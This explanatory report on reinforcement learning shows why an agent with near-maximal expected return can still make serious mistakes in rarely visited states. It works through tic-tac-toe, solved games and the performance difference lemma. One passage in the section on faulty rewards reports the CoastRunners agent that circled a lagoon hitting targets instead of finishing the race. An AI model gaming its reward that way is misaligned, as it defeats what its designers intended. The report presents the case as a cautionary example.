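# Why near-maximal reward does not guarantee perfect play in reinforcement learning

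## Policies, returns and rollouts

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program (the "agent") acts in some environment, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots, and to train language models. They usually judge the result by the average reward the agent collects per attempt. An agent can come very close to the highest possible average and still act badly in some situations. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can illustrate nearly all the terms needed to explain how this happens.

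The agent plays X and moves first, against an opponent who puts each O on a random free square. A *state* is a complete description of the situation, here the board when it is X's turn. An *action* is a move. The *reward* is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end of the game. This is the usual convention for board games, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026). An *episode* is one complete game. The opponent counts as part of the environment because its replies help determine which state follows each of the agent's actions.

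The same terms apply well beyond board games. McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026) applies them to dialogue, where the state is what the speakers have said so far and the action is the next word or sentence. In some environments the agent sees only part of the state, as a poker player does, and must choose its action based on that partial observation.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may be deterministic (always the same move on the same board) or stochastic (a probability for each move). In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, which will produce a move for any board, including boards that never came up in training, but not every move it produces is necessarily good.

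### Return and expected return

The *return* is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in one episode. In noughts and crosses, it is just the result of the game.

Many textbooks and algorithms also use a *discounted* return, in which a reward that arrives t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first page of its introduction to the field, gives two reasons for discounting: people prefer cash now to cash later, and an endless sum of rewards may not converge to a finite number without it. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. Discounting can also change which behaviour is best. With γ = 0.9, a win on X's third move is worth 0.81 and a win on the fifth about 0.66, so the agent gets a higher return by winning sooner. Because board games end anyway, Plaat sets γ to 1 for chess and Go. OpenAI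 notes that practitioners often aim to maximise the undiscounted return but use a discount when estimating values. The scores they publish are generally undiscounted.

Chance enters an episode through the starting state, through the environment's response to each action, and through the policy itself if it is stochastic. The same policy therefore earns different returns in different episodes. Its *expected return* is the average that it would have over infinitely many of them:

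$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, τ (tau) is one complete episode that the policy produces, and R(τ) is that episode's return. In noughts and crosses the expected return is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. An agent that wins 90% of its games, draws 6% and loses 4% has an expected return of 0.86, and so does an agent that wins 93% and loses 7%.

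Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the goal is to choose a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, J. An optimal policy is one with the highest J, and nothing else about its behaviour enters the definition.

### The value of a state and of an action

Expected return grades a policy as a whole. To grade a single decision one needs the value of a state or of an action. Number the squares from 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom, and consider this board with X to move:

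| X | O | O |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | **X** | **6** |
| **7** | **X** | **O** |

O threatens to complete the right-hand column on square 6. X has three possible moves, and the random opponent then has two possible replies, each with probability one half. Whatever happens, at most one free square is left for X's last move, so the results are easy to work out by hand:

| X plays | If O takes the lower-numbered free square | If O takes the higher-numbered free square | Average result |
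|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | O on 4: draw (0) | O on 7: X wins on 4 (+1) | +0.5 |
| 4 | O on 6: O wins (−1) | O on 7: X wins on 6 (+1) | 0 |
| 7 | O on 4: draw (0) | O on 6: O wins (−1) | −0.5 |

The right-hand column holds the *optimal action values*. In symbols, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent is in state s, takes action a, and plays as well as possible from then on. The *optimal state value*, $V^*(s)$, is the expected return from state s with the best play throughout. It equals the value of the best action available:

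$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

On this board, then, $V^*$ is 0.5, and the agent gets it by blocking on square 6.

The same two quantities exist for any policy π. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action a once and follows π afterwards. An agent that picks one of the three moves at random has $V^\pi = 0$ on this board, half a point below the optimum. The action values under π and under best play are equal here because X has no real choice left after this move. Earlier in a game they can differ, since an excellent move may have a low $Q^\pi$ if the agent would mishandle the positions that follow it. $Q^*$ is therefore the right measure of whether an action was a mistake, rather than $Q^\pi$.

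These values all depend on the opponent, which is part of the environment. Against an opponent who always finds the best reply, blocking on 6 is worth 0 and the other two moves are each worth −1. The move to square 4 looks neutral only because the opponent plays randomly, and a competent opponent would win every time after it.

### The agent's choices decide which states it meets

How often the agent faces this board depends on how it plays. In one natural route, X takes the centre, O takes 3 and X takes 8, then each player blocks the other in turn, with O on 2, X on 1 and O on 9. The random opponent makes O's three moves with probabilities 1/8, 1/6 and 1/4, so a policy that plays X's moves in this sequence reaches the board by this route in one game out of 192. An agent that takes square 6 on its second move whenever that square is free will never reach the board.

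The *visitation distribution* of a policy records how often the policy itself reaches each state. For games that always end and carry no discount, one can define it as the expected number of visits to a state in one episode, divided by the expected number of states the agent passes through in one episode. The literature more often uses a discounted version, which *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) presents for a given starting state:

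$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(S_t = s)$$

The discounted state distribution adds up the probability of being in state s at each time step, giving later steps less weight. The factor (1 − γ) makes the values sum to one over all states. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the result slightly "warped" compared with real visit counts, since a state that the agent meets late in an episode counts for less than one it meets early. This matters little for most purposes, but it does matter when estimating how often the agent reaches a dangerous state late in an episode.

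The visitation distribution also depends on other players and outside conditions. If the opponent opens at random but always blocks an immediate threat, instead of playing entirely at random, O's replies on 2 and 9 are certain. The same policy then reaches the board in one game out of eight instead of one in 192, so its decision there matters 24 times as often.

### How researchers arrive at a score

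Nobody can run infinitely many episodes, and outside small or very simple environments nobody can calculate J(π) exactly. Researchers estimate it. They fix the policy, run it for n episodes, and average the returns:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i)$$

Each of these episodes is a *rollout* and gives one sample of the policy's return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes current practice, which is to freeze the policy and switch off exploration (the experimental moves an agent makes to learn) unless the random behaviour is itself being tested. The evaluator runs several episodes for each scenario and random seed, keeps the raw logs, and computes confidence intervals as well as averages. The book's sample code runs five episodes per seed by default.

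If the rollouts are independent, the estimated return is right on average, but any one estimate may be off. For example, if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a policy that wins 90% of its games and loses the rest has an expected return of 0.8. In about one in three tests of ten games, it will win all ten, and its estimated return will be 1.

A published score is rarely just this average. Training also involves chance, so researchers commonly train the agent several times from different random seeds and average the results, and they may average again across tasks. Three to ten runs is normal, because training takes so much computation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) used 100 runs per algorithm on each game to evaluate five algorithms on a benchmark of 26 Atari video games that allows only two to three hours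 of play for learning. Each run's score on a game was its average return over 100 episodes, which makes 260,000 test episodes per algorithm.

Averaging over rollouts estimates the expected return J(π) of one finished policy. Averaging over training runs instead estimates what Agarwal and colleagues call the "true mean", the average that unlimited runs would give, which is a property of the training algorithm. A confidence interval around the mean of several runs therefore does not help much in estimating J(π) for a particular policy. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that such an interval mainly shows how certain the experimenters are about the mean, and that agents from the same algorithm in the same environment can behave very differently from one seed to another. When each agent's behaviour matters, it recommends tolerance intervals, which describe the spread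 across agents.

A published score is sometimes an average over many policies. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), which uses a simulated recommendation task, evaluates the policy for 100 episodes after each of 100 training blocks. It averages the last 25 evaluations for each seed and reports the mean over three seeds. Because training continued between evaluations, the 7,500 episodes behind this figure come from 75 versions of the policy, with 100 episodes for each. The figure is a sensible summary of how well the method performs late in training, but it is weaker evidence about any one of those policies.

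### Where the maximum comes from

To call a score "near-maximal" one must know the maximum, and people have quite different things in mind when they name one.

The rules of a task may set a ceiling on expected return. If a win is worth 1 and no outcome is worth more, no policy can have an expected return above 1. An agent with an expected return of 0.98 is therefore within 0.02 of the best possible policy, and may be closer, since 1 may be unattainable. But a score far below the ceiling may still be the best possible. In noughts and crosses, a perfect opponent never loses, so an agent that draws every game against it has the maximum expected return, which is 0.

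Some games can be solved, meaning that the exact value of the opening position under best play can be computed. Plaat describes a method that starts from the finished positions, where the result is known, and works backwards to the opening, giving each position the value of the best move for whichever side is to play. The method has to cover the positions that matter, which is easy for noughts and crosses but infeasible for most tasks of practical interest.

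Everywhere else, the "maximum" is just a chosen reference point, often the best score so far or human performance. Researchers usually rescale Atari scores, for example, so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human player gets 1. Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, call the upper reference point "optimal performance", though their example of it is the average human, and they describe a statistic called the optimality gap as the distance from optimal performance. With that reference point, a gap of zero would show only that the agent had caught up with an average player, and a better policy might still score much higher.

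A record may also be due partly to luck or to the scoring method. Some researchers report the best evaluation during training instead of the final result, and Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone could change scores by more than the real difference between two algorithms. The published comparison of two algorithms, DER and CURL, had favoured CURL, but when they scored DER with the more generous protocol used for CURL's published results, DER scored far higher than those results.

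We can be confident that a policy is near-maximal only if its score is close to a known ceiling for the task, or if someone has solved the task. A record score, if it is sound, shows that the maximum is at least that high, but a score just below the record may still be far below the maximum.

Even when the maximum is known, a high score does not guarantee that an agent always acts well. The score only estimates the expected return, because n rollouts are a sample. A policy with a high expected return can also still make mistakes, because J(π) averages over the states that the policy happens to visit. Running more episodes improves the estimate, but a policy whose expected return was known exactly could still choose the wrong square on the board above.

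## What counts as perfect play

Perfect play is play without mistakes, where a mistake is an action whose value $Q^*(s,a)$ is lower than $V^*(s)$, the value of the best action in that state. This definition covers a single action in a single state. To call a whole policy perfect, we must also specify the states in which it has to avoid mistakes.

The loosest standard asks only that the policy be *optimal from the start*, meaning that its expected return J(π) is the highest any policy could have. A stricter-looking standard asks that it be *perfect on the states it reaches*. Writing π(a|s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, this requires

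$$Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s) \quad \text{whenever } d^\pi(s) > 0 \text{ and } \pi(a \mid s) > 0$$

This means the policy never makes a mistake in any state it has some chance of visiting. A policy is *perfect on all legal states* if the same equation holds in every state the rules allow, including those the policy never visits.

Against a fixed opponent, a policy is optimal from the start exactly when it plays perfectly in every state it reaches, as long as every episode ends. $V^*$ already assumes the best possible play afterwards, so on average the agent cannot make up for a mistake later, and any chance of making one lowers J(π) below the maximum. A policy with *exactly* the maximum expected return may still do anything in states it never visits. The noughts-and-crosses agent that always takes square 6 early never meets the board on which it would have to block there, so its move on that board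 cannot affect its score.

### Perfect against whom?

Whether a move is a mistake depends on the opponent, because action values do. Suppose a player can either make a safe move that leads to a certain draw or set a trap that wins against nine of the opponent's ten possible replies and loses to the other. If the opponent replies at random, the trap is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the safe move is a mistake. If the opponent always finds the best reply, the trap is worth −1, so setting it is the mistake.

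Training against one fixed opponent pushes an agent toward the best reply to that opponent, which may be a poor policy against others. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is optimal against someone who always plays rock, but it loses every round to someone who always plays scissors. Choosing each option with probability one third is the safest policy, but it earns 0 on average against everybody, even a weak opponent who always plays rock.

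Peter Gerdes raised the same issue about chess in a comment on *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. He argued that a player who wants the highest possible rating should steer imperfect opponents into errors, which is a different aim from perfect play in the game-theoretic sense. Game theorists and researchers who solve games judge a move by its value against the best possible opponent.

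### Weakly and strongly solved games

In a finite two-player game with no chance or hidden information, every position has a definite value: a forced win, a forced loss or a draw. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues point out in *Solving Checkers* that even chess is "solved" in the sense that a known algorithm would find these values given enough time. Definitions of a solved game therefore require a solution that runs on reasonable computing resources.

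A game is *weakly solved* when someone knows the value of the opening position and a strategy that secures it from there. Checkers (English draughts) is the best-known example. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that it is a draw with perfect play, and produced a program that never loses, whichever side it plays. Takizawa claims a similar result for Othello in *Othello is Solved* (2023). A game is *strongly solved* when the correct play is known in every position reachable by legal moves. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum in *checkers solved* that computing all of them would have taken decades.

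A program that never loses may still make mistakes in positions it reaches. If the opponent blunders into a forced loss and the program replies with a move that allows a draw, it has made a mistake but still secured the draw it was guaranteed. Schaeffer and colleagues note that if one side makes a losing mistake, the checkers proof does not necessarily show the other side how to win. A guarantee against the best opponent sets only the minimum result, so it does not require the program to exploit every mistake a weaker opponent makes.

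Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, defines an intermediate level that closes this gap. A game is *semi-strongly solved* when the solution gives the correct value of every position that can arise if at least one player always makes the best move, whatever the other plays. A program using such a solution can exploit every mistake its opponent makes, but the solution need not cover positions that arise only after both players have made mistakes. On a 6×6 Othello board, the main search for a weak solution examined about 1.3 billion positions, and the semi-strong search about 43 billion. The strictest standard, which covers every position that legal play can produce, takes far more computation and storage to check. Takizawa tried to list all of those positions for the same board and ran out of storage after 4.5 trillion, having finished only those with up to 25 of the 36 discs.

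Game theory draws a similar line between two kinds of equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player's equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game from the start, as a weak solution does. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium must remain an equilibrium from every position, including those that neither player's strategy would lead to. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, writes the condition for one player's strategy σ as

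$$-v(T(s,\sigma(s))) = v(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in S$$

Here S is the set of positions in which the player is to move, v(s) is +1, 0 or −1 when the player to move has a forced win, draw or loss, and T(s, σ(s)) is the position after the chosen move. The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next, so v gives the new position's value for the opponent. If the player has a forced win and moves to a drawn position, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so the move is a mistake.

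| Standard, against the best opponent | Solved-game counterpart | Errors it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Secures the game's value from the start | Weakly solved; Nash equilibrium | Giving back an advantage after the opponent errs; anything in positions it avoids |
| Perfect on every position it can be led into | Semi-strongly solved | Anything in positions it avoids |
| Perfect on all legal positions | Strongly solved; subgame-perfect equilibrium | None |

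Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, apply the same distinction to trained agents. They call an agent a *champion* if it gets the best achievable result against any opponent from the normal starting position, and an *expert* if it finds an optimal move in every position that can arise. Their example is a game of Nim with one heap of two counters and, say, 100 heaps of one. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

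The winning first move is to take both counters from the large heap. Each turn then removes one single-counter heap, and since 100 is even, the first player takes the last one. An agent that has learned only "take both counters" therefore plays perfectly from the start when it moves first. But if it faces the heap of two with 99 single counters, taking both leaves an odd number of heaps, and the opponent takes the last. The right move is to take one counter from the heap of two, leaving 100 single counters. The agent never faces this choice in its own games as first player, so it wins all of them. By the definition of Zhou and Riis, it is a champion as first player, but it is not an expert.

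This blunder doesn't matter if the agent always starts from the standard opening and moves first, but it does if someone uses the agent to analyse positions from other people's games or lets it move second.

### Keeping the win, winning quickly and winning by more

A Go program that is 12 points ahead plays a safe-looking move that gives up 3 of them but still has a forced win. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the move has a value of 1, like every other move that keeps the win, and is not a mistake. If the reward is the final margin, the move is a mistake that loses 3 points. Takizawa notes that a different payoff at the end defines a different game and may change which moves are optimal. In Othello, a player with an advantage often has many moves that are good enough to win, but only some of them achieve the largest margin.

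Nobody has solved Go on the full-size board, so the claim that the program "still has a forced win" would rest on the judgement of strong players or programs. $Q^*$ also assumes perfect play afterwards, which the program may not manage. A move that shrinks the lead but keeps the forced win is not a mistake by the standard of $Q^*$, yet it can lower a fallible program's chances of winning because it leaves less room for later errors.

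Speed can also affect whether a move counts as a mistake. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses a Connect Four solver as its oracle. The solver gives a positive score for a forced win, a negative score for a forced loss and 0 for a draw, with larger positive scores for faster wins. A winning disc scores (43 − m)/2, where m is the number of discs already on the board, so the second player scores 18 for winning with its fourth disc and 1 for winning with its last. Researchers who count only the highest-scoring moves as correct will mark a slow but certain win as a mistake, so mistake rates measured against a solver depend on which criterion they chose.

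Ignoring speed altogether can also be a problem. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a player who consults a table of exact values and always picks a move that preserves the value of the position. If the player always makes the same choice in the same position, the game may return to an earlier position and repeat forever. The player then never wins, even though no single move gives up the win. Making no mistakes is therefore equivalent to getting the maximum return only if every episode ends.

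A discount factor below 1 fixes this, because a win that never comes is worth nothing. But it also makes earlier wins worth more, so the optimal move can be a gamble that a player who only cares about winning would consider a mistake. With γ = 0.9, an 85% chance of winning on the third move, with a draw otherwise, is worth about 0.69, slightly more than a certain win on the fifth.

### Bad luck and equally good moves

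When a backgammon player has one move that wins 60% of the time and another that wins 55%, perfect play is to choose the 60% move, even though it still loses four games in ten. In blackjack under ordinary casino rules, even the best policy loses money on average unless the player counts cards, so the maximum expected return is below zero. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) gives a strong solution for a small version of 2048, a puzzle in which new numbered tiles appear at random. A player who follows the solution exactly can still get an unlucky run of tiles.

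This is why *mistake* and *failure* are separate terms. A failure is an episode with a bad outcome, which can happen even when every decision was perfect. A mistake is a bad decision, whatever the outcome. For example, on the noughts-and-crosses board where X should block on square 6, playing on 4 instead is a mistake, but X still wins half the time against the random opponent.

A policy that picks at random between two optimal moves also plays perfectly, since both moves have the value $V^*(s)$. Takizawa's solver uses a tie-breaking rule to return a single move for each position, even when several are optimal, so an agent that chooses a different move has made a mistake only if that move is not optimal. But a policy that chooses a losing move once in a thousand visits to a drawn position does not play that position perfectly, even if its usual move is optimal.

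In games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, judging a player's strategy requires looking at the probabilities of all its actions together. For example, against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every choice earns 0 on average, so no single action looks like a mistake, even though a player who always chooses rock is easy to beat. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* describes the usual goal for such games as a set of strategies close to a Nash equilibrium. Researchers measure the distance from equilibrium by exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain.

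### Superhuman play

Kong and colleagues define superhuman play as results better than those of people or strong existing programs, and perfect play as an optimal move from every legal state. Superhuman play is judged against other players and perfect play against the truth about the game, so evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other. Marion Tinsley, the checkers champion, lost just three games between 1950 and 1991, but he was not perfect. By 1996 the program Chinook was much stronger than any human, but its developers did not prove what perfect play would achieve until 2007.

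A chess program can play very strongly and still be far from perfect. Tables of perfect play exist for chess endings with seven or fewer pieces, and *Truth From Zero?* reports that some of the wins in them take over 500 moves, many of which no program of the time would have found without the tables. AlphaZero had just beaten Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, though critics objected to how Stockfish had been set up. Because chess is unsolved, nobody knows how many of the 72 draws were missed wins.

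A perfect player may get worse results than an imperfect one against weak opponents. If a position is drawn, every move that keeps the draw is equally correct, including dull moves that give the opponent no chance to go wrong. A program that sets traps may win more often. Researchers call a game *ultra-strongly solved* when they also know a strategy that improves the chances of getting more than the game's value from a fallible opponent.

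### When the reward misstates the task

All of these standards take the reward as given. If the reward does not match what people want, even play that earns the maximum reward may be bad. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score comes from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race. Yet it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

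More training on the same reward would not have fixed this, because the designers had rewarded the wrong thing and the highest-scoring policy does not race properly. A different problem is that an agent can make mistakes by the standard of its own reward, even when the designers chose the right reward. The rest of this report assumes that they did.

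## Why a near-maximal expected return leaves room for mistakes

The argument that an agent with a near-maximal expected return can still make serious mistakes has four premises:

A policy's expected return falls short of the maximum by a sum over states. Each state's term is the average number of times the policy visits that state per episode, multiplied by the average value the policy loses through its choice of action there.

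Premise 2: No term is negative, so if the sum is small, every term is small.

A term can be small because the agent rarely visits the state, even if the action it takes there gives up as much value as any action could.

Premise 4: There are states where a bad action gives up a lot of value and which the agent visits rarely or never.

Conclusion: A policy can have a near-maximal expected return and still make the worst possible mistakes in some states.

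Premises 1 and 2 follow from the performance difference lemma. Premise 4 depends on the task and fails in some small environments. The conclusion is only that such policies are possible. Whether training tends to produce them depends on how agents learn.

### The performance difference lemma

The usual reference for the lemma is Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It compares any two policies, here π′ and π, by their discounted expected returns:

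$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\; a \sim \pi'}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

To read the right-hand side, draw a state in proportion to how often π′ visits it, using the discounted visitation distribution. Let π′ choose the action. Then compare the value of taking that action once and following π afterwards with the value of following π from the start. The average of these differences, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), is the difference between the two expected returns. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all the time steps, which is 100 when γ is 0.99. (This is the notation of Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*. Kakade and Langford multiply every value by 1 − γ, which scales both sides equally.)

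To find out how far an agent is from the maximum, let π′ be the agent's policy and π an optimal one. The bracket becomes $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is never positive, because no action is worth more than the best action. It is convenient to reverse the sign and give the result a name. The *gap* of an action is the value it gives up:

$$\Delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

An action's gap is the expected return lost by taking it instead of an optimal action, so the gap is zero for optimal actions and positive for mistakes.

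For episodes that end, the lemma needs no discounting, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose an episode has T steps, numbered from 0 to T − 1, and no reward is available after the last one, so that $V^*(s_T) = 0$. (If the episode has a time limit, the state must include the time left.) By definition, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the average of the next reward plus the optimal value of the next state. The average gap at step t is therefore

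$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta(s_t,a_t)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Now add this up over all the steps. The value $V^*(s_1)$ appears with a minus sign at step 0 and a plus sign at step 1, so it cancels, and so does every other value in the middle of the episode. What remains is $V^*(s_0)$, whose average is the maximum expected return J*, minus the sum of the rewards, whose average is J(π). Hence

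$$J^* - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Delta(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_s n^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\Delta(s,a)$$

where $n^\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state s in one episode. The left-hand side is the policy's *shortfall*. The first equality is the form that Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, use, and Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, state the corresponding result for any two policies. The second equality just groups the steps by state, and it gives us premise 1. Premise 2 follows because visits, probabilities and gaps are never negative.

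On the noughts-and-crosses board from the first section, playing on square 4 instead of blocking on 6 has a gap of 0.5 against the random opponent. If a policy reaches this board once in 192 games and always plays on 4, the mistake lowers its expected return by 0.5/192, or about 0.0026. Always playing on 7, the worst move available, lowers it by about 0.0052. The smaller loss would hardly show in results rounded to two decimal places.

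Each gap is calculated assuming perfect play afterwards, so the same loss is never counted twice in the lemma. Suppose a chess player has a forced win, worth 1, and makes a move that gives a perfect opponent a forced win. That move has a gap of 2, because it lowers the value of the player's position from 1 to -1. Every later move has a gap of 0, however badly the player continues, because the value can't fall any further.

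### Mistakes that barely lower the score

An agent with a small shortfall may make costly mistakes rarely or cheap mistakes often, but it cannot make costly mistakes often.

The most worrying case is a serious mistake in a rare state. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) describes a small environment in which the best first action usually leads to one state but leads to another with a small probability p. If the agent's action in the second state has a value Δ below the best action's, its expected return falls by only pΔ, or 0.001 when p = 0.001 and Δ = 1. A perfect policy would reach that state just as rarely, but a worse first action leads there every time. A state may therefore be rare for every policy that plays well and still be easy for a tester to set up.

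The same arithmetic works for any number of such states. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a policy that errs only in certain states and loses τ (tau) with each mistake. The paper uses the lemma to compute the policy's loss, which is τ times the expected number of mistakes per episode.

Small mistakes can be far more common than large ones. An agent that makes 200 decisions per episode and has a shortfall of 0.0005 loses 0.0000025 per decision on average, and it might do so by choosing a very slightly inferior action every time. Some games have no small mistakes. In a game without chance or hidden information, where only a win, draw or loss counts and the opponent is perfect, every position is worth 1, 0 or −1. Every mistake then lowers the return by at least 1, so an agent can have a small positive shortfall only if it rarely makes mistakes.

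An action whose value is only slightly below that of the best action may still look very different from it. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that when two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in the rewards can switch which one is optimal while barely changing their values. For example, if γ is 0.99 and each reward changes by at most 0.001, each optimal action value changes by at most 0.1. The paper mainly concerns language models, where a mistake that loses little reward can still matter. People read the output and may care a great deal which of two almost equally rewarded answers they get.

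Discounting makes late mistakes look small. In the discounted version of the lemma, a gap at step t is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 1 from a mistake at step 500 lowers the discounted return by about 0.0066. Published scores are usually undiscounted, so they include the same loss in full.

Mistakes in states that the agent never reaches don't lower its expected return. Dann and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light at a crowded junction. A crash is then inevitable, and steering can only slightly change how severe it is. A car that always stops at red lights gets the same expected return whether or not it would steer well after running one. Steering badly would do little extra harm in this example, but under the lemma a state that is never reached has zero weight even if the right action there would avert a disaster.

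An agent with a near-maximal expected return usually loses little by staying away from the states it never visits. Suppose it had to pass through one of those states to earn a much higher return. The action that keeps it away would then have a large gap, and the agent would be taking that action in a state it does visit. If it did so often, its expected return would be well below the maximum. The agent may still play badly if something else puts it in a state it avoids.

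The remaining case is an error that the test opponent does not punish. Every gap in the lemma is measured against that opponent. On the earlier noughts-and-crosses board, for example, the opponent might play at random until two squares are left and then always take the higher-numbered one. If X blocks on 6, O takes 7 and X wins on 4. If X plays on 4, O takes 7 and X wins on 6. Both moves are worth 1, so playing on 4 has a gap of zero. A competent opponent would punish that move, but an agent could play it in every game against this one, even infinitely many, without lowering its score.

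### An agent with an expected return of 0.9995

Consider a delivery robot. Each episode is one delivery, with a return of 1 if the parcel arrives intact and 0 if it does not. In one delivery out of 2,000, the lift is out of order from the start. The robot could still take a ramp, but the agent that controls it always tries the stairs and falls. It succeeds in every other delivery. Its expected return is

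$$\frac{1999}{2000} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2000} \times 0 = 0.9995$$

The best policy takes the ramp when necessary and has an expected return of 1. By the lemma, the agent's expected return is 0.0005 lower, because it faces the broken lift once every 2000 episodes on average and taking the stairs there has a gap of 1.

The building also has a loading yard that the agent's routes never go through. If someone placed the robot there, it would drive off the edge of the loading platform, though a better policy would deliver the parcel. The agent's expected return is 0.9995 with or without this second defect.

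Now move the robot to a building with an older lift, which is out of order for half of all deliveries. The agent has not changed, but its expected return is now

$$\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times 0 = 0.5$$

The best policy still gets 1. If every delivery started in the loading yard instead, the agent would get 0.

A different agent might handle the broken lift correctly but drop the parcel at random in one delivery out of 2,000, whatever the conditions. Its expected return in the first building is also 0.9995, and it stays the same in the second. Anyone choosing between the two agents on their expected returns in the first building would have to choose at random, and half the time would pick the one that does worse in the second building.

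From each starting state, the agent's expected return falls short of the best possible by zero or more, and the overall shortfall is the average of these amounts, weighted by how often each state occurs. If a change in starting conditions makes no state more than k times as common as it was, the overall shortfall can grow at most k-fold. The broken lift became 1,000 times as common, and the shortfall rose from 0.0005 to 0.5, the most this limit allows. For a starting state that never occurred before, such as the loading yard, no finite k exists, so the old score gives no guarantee.

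Kakade and Langford saw this as a problem for learning. They wrote that the expected return from the usual starting states is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", and proposed measuring improvement from a more even spread of starting states. Their guarantee for the resulting policy contains a ratio much like k, which compares how often an optimal policy visits each state with how often the trained policy does.

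Some agents have failure rates well below 1 in 2,000. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained an agent to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. If staying up counted as 1 and falling as 0, its expected return would be about 0.99999. The falls are not necessarily mistakes, because some starting postures may be impossible to hold.

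### What a near-maximal return rules out

One might object that all this makes a high score sound worthless, when an agent that succeeds 99.95% of the time is plainly doing something right. The objection is correct about how often the agent can fail. Suppose that no episode can have a return above a known maximum M, and that the policy's expected return is within e of M. Then Markov's inequality, a basic result of probability theory, gives

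$$\Pr(\text{return} \le M - c) \le \frac{e}{c}$$

This is because if more than a fraction e/c of episodes fell short by c or more, those episodes alone would lower the average by more than e. On a task scored from 0 to 100, an agent with an expected return of 99.5 can score 50 or less in at most 1% of episodes. For the delivery robot, e is 0.0005 and c is 1, so at most one delivery in 2,000 can fail. Exactly one in 2,000 does fail, so the bound cannot be improved without further information.

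The bound holds only if M is the maximum return of a *single episode*, not the best achievable average. Consider a game of pure luck that every policy wins half the time, with a return of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The best expected return is 0.5. If M were set to 0.5, every policy would have a shortfall of zero, even though half of all episodes end in a loss.

We can bound how often the agent makes large mistakes, even in games that involve luck. The sum of the gaps of all the actions it takes in one episode is never negative, and by the lemma the average of this sum is the shortfall J* − J(π). If the shortfall is e, at most a fraction e/c of episodes can contain a mistake with a gap of c or more. This bound works in backgammon as well as in chess, provided we know J*. Probably the most useful guarantee of a near-maximal expected return is that large mistakes are rare under the conditions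 in which the agent earned that return.

The guarantee limits only how often episodes go badly, so the bad episodes may all involve the same broken lift. It is also weak for small shortfalls. If e is 0.01, up to half of all episodes might fall short by 0.02. The guarantee no longer holds when the conditions change.

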